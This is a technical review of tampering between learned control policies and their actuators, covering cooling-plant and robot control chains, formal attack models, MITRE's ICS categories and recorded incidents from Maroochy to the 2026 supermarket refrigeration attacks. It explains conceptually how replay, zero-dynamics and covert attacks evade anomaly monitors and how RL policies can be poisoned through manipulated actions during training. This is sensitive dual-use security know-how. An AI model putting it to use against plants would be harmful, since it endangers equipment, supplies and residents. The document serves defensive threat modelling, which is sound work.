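# Tampering between a learned control policy and its actuators: threats, detection and defences

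## How a policy's output reaches a physical actuator

A learned control policy is a trained model, often a neural network, that maps sensor readings to control commands. These commands take physical effect only through actuators, such as motors, valves, pumps and breakers, which turn a signal into movement, flow or current. The actuation channel connects the model's output to the actuator's movement. It consists of software that converts the output into engineering units, one or more networks, an industrial computer, and the electronics that power the actuator. An actuator attack tampers with this channel so that the command applied to the equipment differs from the one the controller issued.

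In most deployments so far, a learned policy sits on top of an older, conventional control system rather than replacing it. A conventional controller compares a measured quantity with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts an actuator to reduce the difference. The most common kind, the PID controller, computes its adjustment from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. In factories, this calculation usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer wired to the equipment. Large plants link many of these control loops into a distributed control system (DCS), and large buildings use a similar system called a building management system. Engineers call all of this operational technology (OT).

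### One command through a cooling plant

The running example is a policy that cools buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials on two chiller plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, restaurants and flats. A chiller plant cools water, pumps it through the building to absorb heat from indoor air, and expels that heat outdoors. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes, in this case low energy use.

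Every five minutes, the plant's sensors record temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running, and the policy receives 50 of these values. It has about a minute to return 12 commands, each of which either gives a setpoint, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, or switches a machine on or off. To choose them, the software samples about 100,000 combinations of commands that respect fixed limits. Neural networks predict each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measured quantities that the building's managers want to keep within bounds. The software discards any combination predicted to push one of these quantities out of bounds, and usually chooses the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

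Many other policies skip the search. The network outputs a number on an abstract scale, say from −1 to 1, and ordinary software scales it to the permitted physical range. If the permitted range for the chilled water is 5 to 10 °C, an output of −0.2 becomes a setpoint of 7 °C. An output of −1.3 would become 4.25 °C, which is below the range, so the software clips it to 5 °C.

The 7 °C command crosses a network to the building management system, which in the trials checked each action for safety and could modify it before passing it on. In a typical plant, a PLC or similar local controller then acts on the command. If the water is leaving at 8 °C, the controller increases cooling by sending a signal to a drive (the power electronics that set a motor's speed) or to the motor that positions a valve. The compressor or pump speeds up, or the valve opens further, and the water cools over the next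 few minutes. The next sensor snapshot records the result, and the cycle repeats.

The applied command can come to differ from the issued one at any of these handovers, and tampering is only one possible cause. The management system's safety checks can legitimately change a command. During the trials, engineers also revised the software that read the policy's actions and sent raw commands to the equipment several times, and temperature sensors drifted out of calibration. A monitor (a program that looks for attacks or faults) has to distinguish tampering from discrepancies with innocent causes like these.

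### Setpoints, direct commands and sequences

The cooling policy sets targets, and conventional controllers work to reach them. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a factory heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Every three minutes, the policy writes to an interface on the PLC, switching each boiler or generator off or choosing one of two fixed setpoints for it. These choices overwrite the PLC's own supervisory rules, but its local logic still sequences pumps and valves and regulates temperature. If the temperature in the buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C when the factory is producing), the rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range.

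Direct control removes one of these layers. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a policy adjusts two valves on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. The existing control system had failed to automate those valves, and according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators had been setting them by hand. The policy's commands still pass through the plant's distributed control system (DCS), but no separate temperature or level controller calculates the valve positions.

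The effect of a false command depends on whether the policy sends setpoints to a local controller or drives the valve itself. The local controller will accurately carry out a false setpoint that stays inside the permitted range, but it still applies its own limits and pace, which bound how abruptly the equipment can move. A false valve position passes through less of the conventional control logic before it reaches the plant. An attacker below the PLC faces a local control loop only if the policy sets targets for that loop rather than driving the valve directly.

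Policies also differ in how many commands they issue at a time. The cooling policy issues one set and waits for fresh readings. Many robot policies issue a short sequence, called an action chunk, from a single observation. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. It distinguishes the prediction horizon, the number of actions in the chunk, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before it uses a new chunk. In the paper's two simulated benchmarks, the best prediction horizon was about one second. One benchmark ran at 25 actions per second, so its best chunk had 25 actions. If a robot executes all 25, the last one is based on an observation 24 steps old, plus the time the model took to compute.

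Until the next chunk arrives, the policy runs open-loop, without using new readings. Yeh, Mou and Gu (2026), in *DREAM-Chunk*, note that this makes execution brittle when hardware does not carry out its commands exactly. Tampering produces the same kind of error. The arm ends up somewhere other than where the remaining actions were planned for, and the policy cannot respond until it runs again. Shortening the execution horizon can also make performance worse. Li and colleagues got the best results from one version of their policy with 5 actions per chunk and from a more heavily trained version with 15. The more heavily trained version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so frequent replanning kept repeating the slow start.

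The cooling policy makes decisions far less often, once every five minutes, but a building's temperature also changes slowly. The important measure is how much the equipment's state can change between two decisions, relative to the change that would damage it.

### The loop in two equations

Control engineers usually describe such a loop with a state-space model. The state, x, is a list of the numbers that determine how the equipment will behave next, such as the water temperatures at various points of the plant. With k counting time steps, the model is

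xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B ũₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

The next state is A·state + B·applied command + noise, and the sensor reading is C·state + noise. The matrix A describes how the plant evolves on its own, B describes how strongly each command affects each part of the state, and C describes which parts the sensors measure. The noise terms, w and v, cover everything the model leaves out, from weather to sensor error.

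The tilde on ũ marks the applied command, as distinct from u, the command the controller issued. This notation follows Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*. In their terms the system behaves nominally when there is no physical fault, the applied command equals the issued one, and the readings that reach the controller equal those the sensors sent. Tampering with the actuation channel breaks the equality between the commands:

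ũₖ = uₖ + Γ aₖ

Here a is the injected term, and Γ is a matrix of zeros and ones that places it on the channels the attacker can reach. In the cooling example, u has 12 entries. An attacker who can reach only one chilled-water setpoint can change that entry, while the other 11 arrive as issued. The definition also covers replacing a command outright, because the injected term can be the difference between the false value and the true one.

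The model's matrices are fixed, so it describes a plant well only near one operating condition. Some chiller plants, however, switch between two quite different modes, running their compressors in warm weather and cooling the water passively in cold weather. Teixeira and colleagues also assume that the network neither loses nor delays data, which isolates the effect of an attack but makes real installations look more reliable than they are. Replacing their linear controller with a learned policy, which is nonlinear, leaves the plant equations unchanged, so theory that predates learned control still applies to a large part of the problem.

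### Feedback, false readings and a corrupted policy

Feedback partly corrects an injected command, just as it corrects a draught from an open door. The disturbance shifts the state, the sensors measure the shift, and the controller's next command counteracts part of it. As a made-up example, let x be the water's deviation from its target temperature in degrees, with A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, and suppose an attacker adds 2 degrees to every command. If the controller doesn't respond, the water drifts to 2 degrees above target. If it issues a command of −4x, the deviation rises to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 degrees in the first three steps and settles at 0.4, so feedback removes four-fifths of the effect. A controller that also acts on accumulated error, such as a PID controller, would remove a constant offset completely if the actuator had enough range left, but could still lag behind a changing one.

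Which loop corrects the tampering depends on where the attacker injects it. If the attacker alters the valve signal below the PLC, the PLC's temperature loop counteracts the change within its fast cycle. If the attacker alters the setpoint above the PLC, that loop tracks the false target, and the policy has to correct the error at its next decision. The cooling policy may correct very little if the shift stays within its limits, because its objective is to keep energy use low within those limits, not to hold a particular temperature.

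When sensor readings are falsified, the controller computes a harmful command from false data, and the actuator applies it as issued. Limits on commands still apply to that command, wherever they sit in the chain. Actuator tampering can alter a command after the limits have been applied, in which case the altered value is never checked. If only the actuator path is tampered with, the sensor readings remain genuine, so a monitor can compare them with the readings the issued commands should have produced (the difference is the residual). Falsified readings make that comparison unreliable.

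An attacker can also corrupt the policy itself by altering the model or its training. The controller then receives true readings but issues bad commands, which the actuators carry out as issued, so neither channel has to be tampered with while the plant is running. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, sort attacks on learned controllers by the signal the attacker changes: the rewards, the observations or the action commands. They list attacks on actuators, and defences against them, among the gaps in the research. The types of attack can overlap in practice. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on the newest data. In a system like theirs, weeks of tampering with commands could also affect the policy if the logs recorded the commands issued rather than those applied.

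### Where deployed policies sit

Data-centre cooling has the longest public record. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a cloud-based system that was already controlling cooling in several Google data centres. The system sent its actions from the cloud to the site, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before executing them. Whether this counts as reinforcement learning is disputed, but the answer doesn't affect the actuation channel. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to it, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes the Google system because it lacks a public primary source, and classes the two building trials as field experiments, not a broad rollout.

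In a pilot that Meta began in 2021, a policy directly controlled the supply-airflow setpoint, which determines how fast the fans run. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water. Operators' savings figures deserve some caution, since Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that they are not always comparable, and they have little bearing on security. Meta has since extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). At Equinix, another data-centre operator, the policy's recommendations pass through a gateway that translates them for the local systems and withholds any that would take the site outside safe operating limits. The system is in use at several sites, with a wider rollout under evaluation,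 according to Benitez (2026) in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*. The gateway is a safeguard, but it also adds a link that every command must pass through.

ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant is the main industrial example of direct control. The policy first ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, and its supplier, Yokogawa (2023), announced formal adoption after a trial of almost a year. In 2026, ENEOS's Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that the policy had been in operation for more than four years. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, adds that fixed rules limit the policy's commands, that the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic cut-outs) remain active, and that operators can switch the policy off. Yokogawa reports that during the first 35 days, operators telephoned a manager several times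 to ask whether they could switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The policy was working properly, but staff who have learned to accept strange but harmless valve movements may be slower to question a movement that the policy never commanded.

In robots, learned components can be far from the motors or close to them. Boston Dynamics sells a four-legged robot, Spot, whose walking controller predicts the robot's motion from a physical model and optimises its next steps. The company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes a learned policy that works with that controller, and a software update has put the policy on customers' robots. Figure's humanoid robot has learned components much closer to the motors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a system in which one network sets target positions for the joints 200 times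 a second, and a second network turns them into actuator commands 1,000 times a second. The second network fills the role that a conventional temperature loop has in a building. Figure has shown the robot unloading a dishwasher and calls the results early.

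## What the attacker wants, can change and knows

A threat model describes what an owner has to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what harm would follow. *ISADM* (2025), which proposes a method for building such models, points out that attackers rarely reach their target asset directly, so protecting only the asset is not enough. For a learned controller, the asset is usually a machine, such as a chiller or a distillation column, and the actuation channel is the last part of the path to it.

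### Goals

Someone who tampers with control signals can choose how much damage to do along a continuous range, as Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, whereas an attempt to read or alter a file either succeeds or fails.

Theorists most often study attacks that aim to push the equipment out of its safe set, the physical states in which nothing breaks and nobody is in danger. Teixeira and colleagues assume the state starts inside this set and count an attack as successful if the state leaves it. In their water-tank experiments, that meant emptying a tank or making one overflow.

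Wearing out equipment doesn't fit this definition well. False commands could start and stop a compressor far more often than its maker intended while every temperature and pressure stayed within limits. The damage builds up over many cycles, so a safe set captures it only if the state includes something like a running count of starts.

An attacker may also want to lower output or quality. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) represent performance as a signal that should stay near zero, such as the gap between a tank's level and its target, and ask how large an attacker can make that signal without setting off an alarm. An attack on the cooling policy might raise energy use by a few per cent, which staff could easily attribute to the weather.

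An attacker who wants to stop operation altogether can switch machines off directly or trigger the plant's own safeguards to shut them down. *Safety Graph* (2026), a study of industrial safety procedures, assumes an attacker who cannot alter those procedures but can exploit their side effects. For example, a shutdown that protects a chiller also removes cooling from whatever the chiller serves.

The attacker's remaining goal is to block a protective action so that an ordinary fault later causes damage. Protective functions are dormant most of the time, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, warns that a plant can therefore appear fine after someone has disabled them. A monitor that compares commands with physical response has nothing to detect until the fault occurs.

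How much the attacker needs to hide depends on the goal. Wear and lost quality build up slowly, so an attacker who wants to cause them has to go unnoticed for weeks or months. An attacker who only wants to stop the plant may not care about an alarm that sounds afterwards.

### The attack space

Teixeira and colleagues divide an attacker's means into three kinds. Prior knowledge is what the attacker already knows about the plant, the controller and the monitor. Disclosure resources are the command and sensor channels the attacker can read. Disruption resources are the channels the attacker can change or block, plus any direct physical access. Teixeira (2014) gives the monitor's algorithm as an example of prior knowledge, a device that eavesdrops on private data as a disclosure resource, and a device that forges control commands as a disruption resource.

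In symbols, the injected term at step k is

aₖ = g(K, Iₖ)

where K is the prior knowledge, Iₖ is everything the attacker has read so far, and g is the attacker's strategy. The matrix Γ in the loop equations represents the third axis, because it determines which channels the injected term can reach. Reading on its own changes nothing in the plant.

The table places five scenarios in this space.

| Scenario | What it is | Prior knowledge | Reading | Changing or blocking |
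|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Commands or readings fail to arrive | None | None | Blocks the affected channels |
| Replay | Old readings hide a disturbance that is happening now | None for the playback; the disturbance may need some | The channels to be replayed | The same channels, plus a way to disturb the plant |
| Bias injection | A constant offset, introduced slowly | How the plant and monitor settle under a constant offset | None | Some command or sensor channels |
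| Zero-dynamics | False commands drive internal motion that the readings do not show | A perfect model of the plant, but not of the controller or monitor | None | All command channels |
| Covert | False commands, with readings altered to cancel their visible effect | Full models of the plant, controller and monitor | All command and sensor channels | All command and sensor channels |

A local version of the zero-dynamics attack needs the model and the command channels of only one part of the plant.

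Teixeira and colleagues staged all of these attacks, except the covert one, on four connected water tanks controlled by a remote computer over a wireless network. Losing 90% of the sensor messages had no significant effect on the water levels. In the replay trial, the attacker drained a tank through its tap while the controller received old readings from one sensor, and no alarm sounded. A bias on one pump and one sensor made a tank overflow after about 155 seconds without setting off an alarm.

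The zero-dynamics attack targeted both pumps and emptied a tank in about 25 seconds. It set off the alarm only after the tank was empty and a pump had reached its limit. The tanks were arranged differently in the bias and zero-dynamics trials, so the times do not show that either attack is generally faster.

Denial of service, bias injection and zero-dynamics attacks can work through the command path alone, but replay and covert attacks also need the sensor path. A monitor with its own trustworthy sensors would therefore remove the concealment that replay and covert attacks depend on.

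Bias and zero-dynamics attacks do not require the attacker to read traffic during the attack, so encryption that only keeps traffic private would not stop a well-informed attacker from carrying out either. It would still keep an attacker from learning about the plant by reading traffic over time. The attacker in *Privacy and Security in Network Controlled Systems via Dynamic Masking* (2022), for example, starts with only two general facts about the plant and estimates the rest from the data on the network.

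### What the main theories assume

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) assumes an attacker, or a group working together, with the exact plant model, unlimited computing power and a view of the full state at every moment, including the parts that no sensor measures. The attacker can also act directly on any part of the state and alter any sensor reading. A false command is a special case in which the attacker acts on the state only through the term BΓaₖ. Replay and covert attacks are also special cases.

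Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, confine the attacker to the actuation channel because it is as likely to be compromised as the sensor channel, especially over wireless links, and researchers had studied it much less. Their attacker knows the plant model and every command the controller issues, remembers everything, and can replace the command with any other. The attacker also knows how large the noise typically is, but not its actual values. In the cooling plant, the attacker would know how much the outdoor temperature varies but not what it will be this afternoon.

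Pasqualetti and colleagues give the attacker more access, but their basic model contains no noise, so they study which attacks leave no trace. Bai and colleagues' attacker cannot change the readings but can hide an attack's effect among random variations that the monitor has to tolerate, so they study how much damage can pass for noise.

An attacker may also know a learned controller's trained model and training algorithm in advance, but may not need either. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who alters a policy's actions during training. The aim is to make the policy learn a behaviour the attacker has chosen, while altering as few actions as possible. The attacker starts with no model of the environment or the policy, and sees only the states, actions and rewards.

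The paper compares six methods of manipulating actions, three of which need no prior knowledge of the environment or the policy. Keeping a policy's design secret is therefore weak protection. But seeing every state, action and reward requires a great deal of access, which could be harder to get in a real plant than a description of the model.

### Strong guarantees and unlikely attacks

A monitor that catches everything an all-knowing attacker could do also catches everything a less informed attacker with the same access could do, because the all-knowing attacker could do the same things. A guarantee that assumes the attacker knows little may fail as soon as the attacker obtains a plant manual. Anand and colleagues therefore treat full knowledge as a worst-case benchmark, although they note that real attackers may have only partial knowledge or none.

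An attack is less likely if it requires complete knowledge of the system. *Risk-based Security Measure Allocation Against Injection Attacks on Actuators* (2023) assumes the attacker has the full system model, but acknowledges that uncertainty makes the model hard to know in practice. It also bounds the total size of the attack because actuators have physical limits.

Anand and colleagues estimate an attack's likelihood by counting the components the attacker would have to compromise. In a standard test model of a power grid, they find that someone attacking one generator would need two to six additional actuators, depending on the generator, to leave no trace in the monitor's residual. They rate the attack that needs two as highly likely and those that need five or six as unlikely.

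The count is a useful first estimate, but it doesn't reflect how hard each channel is to reach. In the cooling plant, all 12 commands pass through the building management system, so an attacker who controls that system can change all of them with roughly the effort needed to change one. The "all command channels" entry in the table is therefore less demanding than it looks.

A guarantee that holds against a very knowledgeable attacker can still depend on a doubtful assumption about access. Much of the literature assumes that an attacker tampers with sensors or actuators but not both, as do Anand and colleagues for most of their review. An attacker who has full knowledge and can tamper with both can mount a covert attack, which is provably undetectable. The assumption about access therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the one about knowledge.

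### The same ground in MITRE's categories

Security teams in industry more often use ATT&CK for ICS, a public list of what attackers do inside industrial control systems (ICS), launched by MITRE (2020). According to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), the list grew out of patterns in real incidents and concentrates on the lower levels of control, close to the equipment. It groups techniques under tactics, which MITRE defines as the reason for an action. The October 2026 version has 12 tactics and 78 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

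The categories correspond roughly to the goals and axes above.

| Goal or means | Nearest ATT&CK for ICS categories |
|---|---|
| Gaining knowledge and reading data | Discovery; Collection |
| Changing commands or setpoints | Unauthorized Message (Command Message); Modify Parameter |
| Falsifying readings | Unauthorized Message (Reporting Message) |
| Blocking commands or readings | Block Operational Technology Message |
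| Leaving the safe set | Damage to Property; Loss of Safety |
| Wearing out equipment | Damage to Property |
| Lowering output or quality | Loss of Productivity and Revenue |
| Stopping operation | Loss of Availability |
| Blocking a protective action | Inhibit Response Function; Loss of Protection |

Older documents use some different names. In April 2026, for example, MITRE replaced "Unauthorized Command Message" with the present two-level category.

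The catalogue covers steps that the equations leave out, such as getting into a network and moving through it, but it describes the physical side of an attack much more coarsely than they do. A crude offset and a zero-dynamics attack would both count as unauthorized command messages, although only the zero-dynamics attack requires a perfect model of the plant.

Most of the theory assumes an attacker who stays hidden, but MITRE's *Impair Process Control* (2018) notes that the results of interfering with a process are "often self-revealing". The record of attacks behind MITRE's catalogue may exaggerate this, because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

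### A threat model for the cooling plant

The details of a particular building matter more here than a general list of threats. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (2026) assessed a municipal heating system and could estimate its risks only after reconstructing how the parts were connected and where the trust boundaries lay. An owner can still start from the full public list of threats in *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026), which covers climate control for indoor growing and so shares components with building automation. The model below is illustrative and does not assess the buildings in the trials.

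The assets are the chillers, pumps and cooling towers, and the cooling the occupants depend on. The commands and sensor values need protection because they determine what the machines do. The limits in the building management system, the policy's model, and the logs used to retrain it also need protection.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts that different people run or protect. A command from the policy crosses one when it enters the building's network, another when the management system checks it and passes it to a local controller, and a third when it travels over the wiring to a drive or valve motor. The management system's check matters most, although it cannot catch a change made after that point. Remote maintenance connections can add boundaries that are not shown on any drawing of the control loop.

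The most plausible outside attacker resembles the one in *Safety Graph*, who already has access to the office network, uses publicly known weaknesses and can reach only what the network allows. They probably know little about the plant at first. A maintenance contractor or disgruntled employee may know the plant well and have permission to change its settings. Authentication and encryption do little against such insiders, as Pasqualetti and colleagues note. Someone with access to the plant room could bypass every software limit, but perhaps only on one or two machines. An attacker seems unlikely to have a near-perfect model of the plant at a shopping complex, but more likely to have one at a large data centre.

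The worst physical outcome is probably a wrecked chiller and a building without cooling during a heatwave. Water that freezes inside a chiller can burst its tubes, and repeated starts wear out compressors. Chillers normally have their own cut-outs to prevent both, so an attacker would have to bypass or disable them. A false setpoint within the permitted range is more likely to waste energy or make rooms uncomfortable. However, the trials included a complex with flats, where a long loss of cooling in extreme heat could endanger frail residents even if no equipment were damaged.

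These conclusions rest on assumptions that the owner can check:

- The chillers' cut-outs work independently, and nobody can change them from the management system. If someone can, an attacker in that system may be able to cause lasting damage.
- At least some important readings reach the monitor by a path that the commands don't share. If everything passes through one server, whoever controls it has the access that replay and covert attacks require.
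- Few people can change limits and alarm settings, and each change leaves a record that staff review.
- The logs used for retraining record the commands applied as well as those issued.
- Staff can return the plant to conventional control before the building overheats, and that fallback doesn't rely on the link under attack.

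## What recorded industrial attacks did to physical equipment

Few publicly recorded attacks have visibly disturbed physical equipment, and the best-documented ones span 26 years. They are the main evidence on whether real attackers resemble those in the threat models. The important details in each case are what the attackers altered (a command, a setpoint, the control logic, the operators' display or a safety function), what the equipment then did, how staff noticed, and what limited the harm.

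### Ordinary commands to pumps and breakers

In early 2000, Vitek Boden sent radio commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, which stopped pumps that should have been running and kept alarms from reaching the control centre. Boden had worked for the firm that installed the stations' control equipment, and the council had turned him down for a job. Abrams and Weiss (2008), in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, count at least 46 occasions on which he interfered. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

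Staff first looked for faults, since the system was still new. An engineer who recorded the radio traffic worked out that somebody was sending the messages on purpose, and in April police caught Boden with a radio and a computer in his car. Technicians could fix individual pumps, but no independent safeguard stopped the spills, and the interference continued until his arrest. Boden fits the insider in the cooling plant's threat model because he knew the system well and used the same kind of equipment as its engineers.

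*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes coordinated attacks on three Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015, which cut power to about 225,000 customers. While operators watched the cursors move on their screens, the attackers used the operators' own control software to send valid commands that opened circuit breakers. They also damaged the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, and power came back within one to six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for a long time.

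A second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a single transmission substation north of Kyiv. This time malware, rather than a person at a console, issued the commands to open the breakers. The city lost about a fifth of its night-time supply for a little over an hour, until engineers restored it by hand. Slowik (2019), in *CRASHOVERRIDE*, argues that the blackout was meant to be only the first stage. The malware also contained a component aimed at protection relays, the devices that detect electrical faults and disconnect the affected equipment. With the relays disabled, crews hurrying to restore power could have damaged the equipment. The component failed, so this interpretation is based on the malware's design rather than observed damage.

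In a similar but smaller case in Denmark in 2024, attackers interfered with the water pressure at a utility near Køge, south of Copenhagen. Pipes burst and several customers temporarily lost their water, according to the Danish broadcaster DR, cited in SecurityWeek's *Denmark Blames Russia for Cyberattacks Ahead of Elections and on Water Utility*. The attackers most likely changed a pump command or pressure setting, though the published accounts give little detail on this. Torsten Schack Pedersen, the minister responsible for resilience, described the damage as limited.

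### Altered logic and a false display

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, comes closest to the attacks that theorists study. It changed the logic running on the plant's PLCs. One version sped up the centrifuge motors and later slowed them almost to a standstill, each time briefly and with weeks of normal running in between. An older version closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Both versions put stress on the rotors.

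Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that during the pressure attack the malware played back sensor readings it had recorded earlier. These made the plant appear normal to operators and to any monitoring software that relied on the same readings. This is the replay scenario from the attack space, carried out against a working plant.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from international inspectors' records, which showed that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this type also broke often in ordinary use, so Stuxnet may not account for all the replacements.

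Plant staff seem to have replaced the centrifuges without knowing why they were failing. In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found the malware while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. Langner thinks the attackers could have destroyed far more centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out slowly so that staff would blame the plant's own engineering. If so, the attackers' wish to stay hidden limited the harm more than any defence did.

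### A safety system that shut the plant down

In 2017, attackers reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This is a separate controller used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is exceeded. FireEye (2017), the security company that investigated, reported in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* that the attackers were trying to reprogram the safety controllers when some controllers failed an internal consistency check. The controllers shut the process down, which led the owner to investigate.

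FireEye judged that the attackers had not intended to shut down the plant and were developing the ability to cause physical damage. The recorded physical effect was lost production. If the reprogramming had succeeded, the plant would have kept running without its protection.

Julian Gutmanis, who took part in the response, later said that the same intrusion had caused a shutdown at the plant about two months earlier. Engineers had treated that shutdown as a technical fault.

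### Poland, 29 December 2025

On a cold day shortly before New Year, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

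At the farms, the attackers wrecked the software of the industrial computers that pass readings and commands between each site and the grid operator. The operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. Even losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

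In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays. This had no reported physical effect, but it removed a safeguard against electrical faults. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to erase data on the company's computers, but security software blocked them before the attack could affect the plant.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the attackers had also hit a fourth target, a smaller heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. There they did reach the physical process. According to plant staff, the attackers switched several PLCs to their stopped state and set a password so that nobody could restart or reprogram them. A steam turbine and the system that treats water for the process shut down, and the plant's combined generation of heat and electricity stopped.

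CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers were active in the plant's network from about 5:30 to 10:10 in the morning. The attack took effect at around 7:00, and staff began recovery at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. Staff reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the control logic. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity.

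The attackers also connected to two motor drives and tried but failed to reach others. The investigators could not determine what, if anything, the attackers did to the two they reached. A setting changed in a drive takes effect downstream of every limit in the PLC.

The plant didn't recognise the event as an attack. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and management assumed that one of them had made a mistake, so it told CERT Polska about the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated further because it knew about the other attacks that morning. Without them, the stoppage could easily have been recorded as a contractor's error. CERT Polska needed more than three months to confirm what had happened.

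### Refrigeration in October and November 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets and forced the equipment to defrost. Shops had to throw out fresh and frozen food, and several reported fires, according to *Hackers overheated freezers at 700 French supermarkets* (Canelakes, 2026). These attacks are the closest recorded parallel to the cooling plant used as an example here. The controllers hold temperatures, run defrost cycles and accept remote commands, much as a building management system does.

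The reported number of affected shops rose over time. Two days after the attack, *Cyberattaque contre des frigos connectés de supermarchés* (Barbarit, 2026) listed roughly 490 shops, made up of 300 Intermarché and Netto, 80 Carrefour, 80 Coopérative U and about 30 Monoprix, plus several E. Leclerc. The finance minister, Roland Lescure, later told Parliament that about 700 of the country's roughly 10,000 supermarkets were affected. His figure is now the usual one, but it is a round number and does not come from a published inventory.

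Canelakes writes that some units reached 122 °F (50 °C). The food in them may not have been that hot, because a defrost heater warms the cooling coil first and the food much later. Still, 50 °C is far above any temperature a freezer needs, which suggests that the controllers had no effective upper limit or that the forced defrosting bypassed it.

On 2 November, attackers shut down or reprogrammed refrigeration equipment at at least 115 supermarkets in Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Luxembourg, Ireland, Romania and Estonia. The same night, the same or other attackers changed temperatures in cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service. Those changes were discovered quickly, and the service said it lost no blood products. The supermarkets in the October attack did lose stock, perhaps because it came overnight from Sunday to Monday, when few staff were there to see a thermometer.

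The attackers did not need great skill. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency, told the Senate on 21 October that the controllers were directly reachable from the internet and had only weak passwords, as Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reports. Strubel rejected some analysts' suspicion that the attackers had used recently documented software flaws.

According to IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026), five US agencies warned in a fact sheet on 5 November that attackers can force refrigeration units into continuous heating and defrost cycles. Possible results include spoiled stock, shorter equipment life and fire. Operators may also be unable to see the current temperature. The US military is investigating refrigeration failures at six or more shops on its bases, which the Pentagon is treating as a suspected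 hack. Nobody has publicly connected those failures with the European attacks.

A few hours of defrosting, an otherwise legitimate operation, can destroy frozen food and blood, which have much narrower tolerances than offices. The cooling plant's threat model, in which a false setpoint within the permitted range would mostly waste energy or make rooms uncomfortable, therefore holds for offices but not for cold storage. Every freezer has to defrost, so a check that only tests whether a command is allowed would let the attack through. The check would have to limit how long and how often a unit defrosts.

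### Warnings from 2026

The best-known official warning of 2026 describes preparation for attacks rather than physical harm. In August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts for exploring and attacking PLCs, and were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The most targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals, food, manufacturing and commercial facilities. The targeted models included safety controllers.

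The agencies believe the attackers were mainly learning about their targets and testing their tools so they could cause disruption later. In terms of the attack space, they were using the ability to read data to build prior knowledge. The advisory lists possible consequences, such as damaged equipment and manipulated interlocks, but reports no plant where these had happened.

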